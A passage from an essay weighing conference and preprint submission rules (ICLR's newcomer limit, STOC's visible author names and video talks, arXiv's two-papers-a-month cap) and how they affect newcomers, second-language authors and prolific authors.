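ICLR's rule for newcomers shows how hard it is to limit poor papers without also limiting good ones. Each author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of submissions for 2026 had no qualified author. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, yet they say many were excellent. About 40% of the papers with no qualified author shared an author with another such paper, so the rule could have affected at most 8% of all submissions that year. The rule also gives newcomers a reason to list an established researcher who contributed nothing as an author. The organisers acknowledge this and say they are watching for it.

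Letting reviewers see authors' names may also hurt newcomers. In a 2017 experiment at another computer science conference, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found that reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous researchers and leading universities. STOC's committee wanted authors to stand behind their work, but it could have achieved much of this by revealing the names after the decisions, as ICLR does.

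AI removes an old disadvantage for people who write in a second language, and STOC doesn't require authors to disclose help with grammar. The video may bring the disadvantage back. Reviewers must ignore production quality, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. A nervous speaker with halting English could understand every line of a proof and still give a poor talk. Authors can ask the committee's chair for an exception, but they have to know in advance that they need one. It would be fairer to respond to a poor talk by sending the author written questions.

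Prolific authors have the clearest complaint about arXiv's limit. Avasthi (2026), in a post that she says she organised with AI, argues that people who use automation can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much free time volunteers have. Rejected papers also count towards the limit of two a month, so a moderator's mistake uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. But Dietterich says that before the limit, the large number of poor papers was delaying good ones by days or weeks, including papers by authors who submit only one a year.
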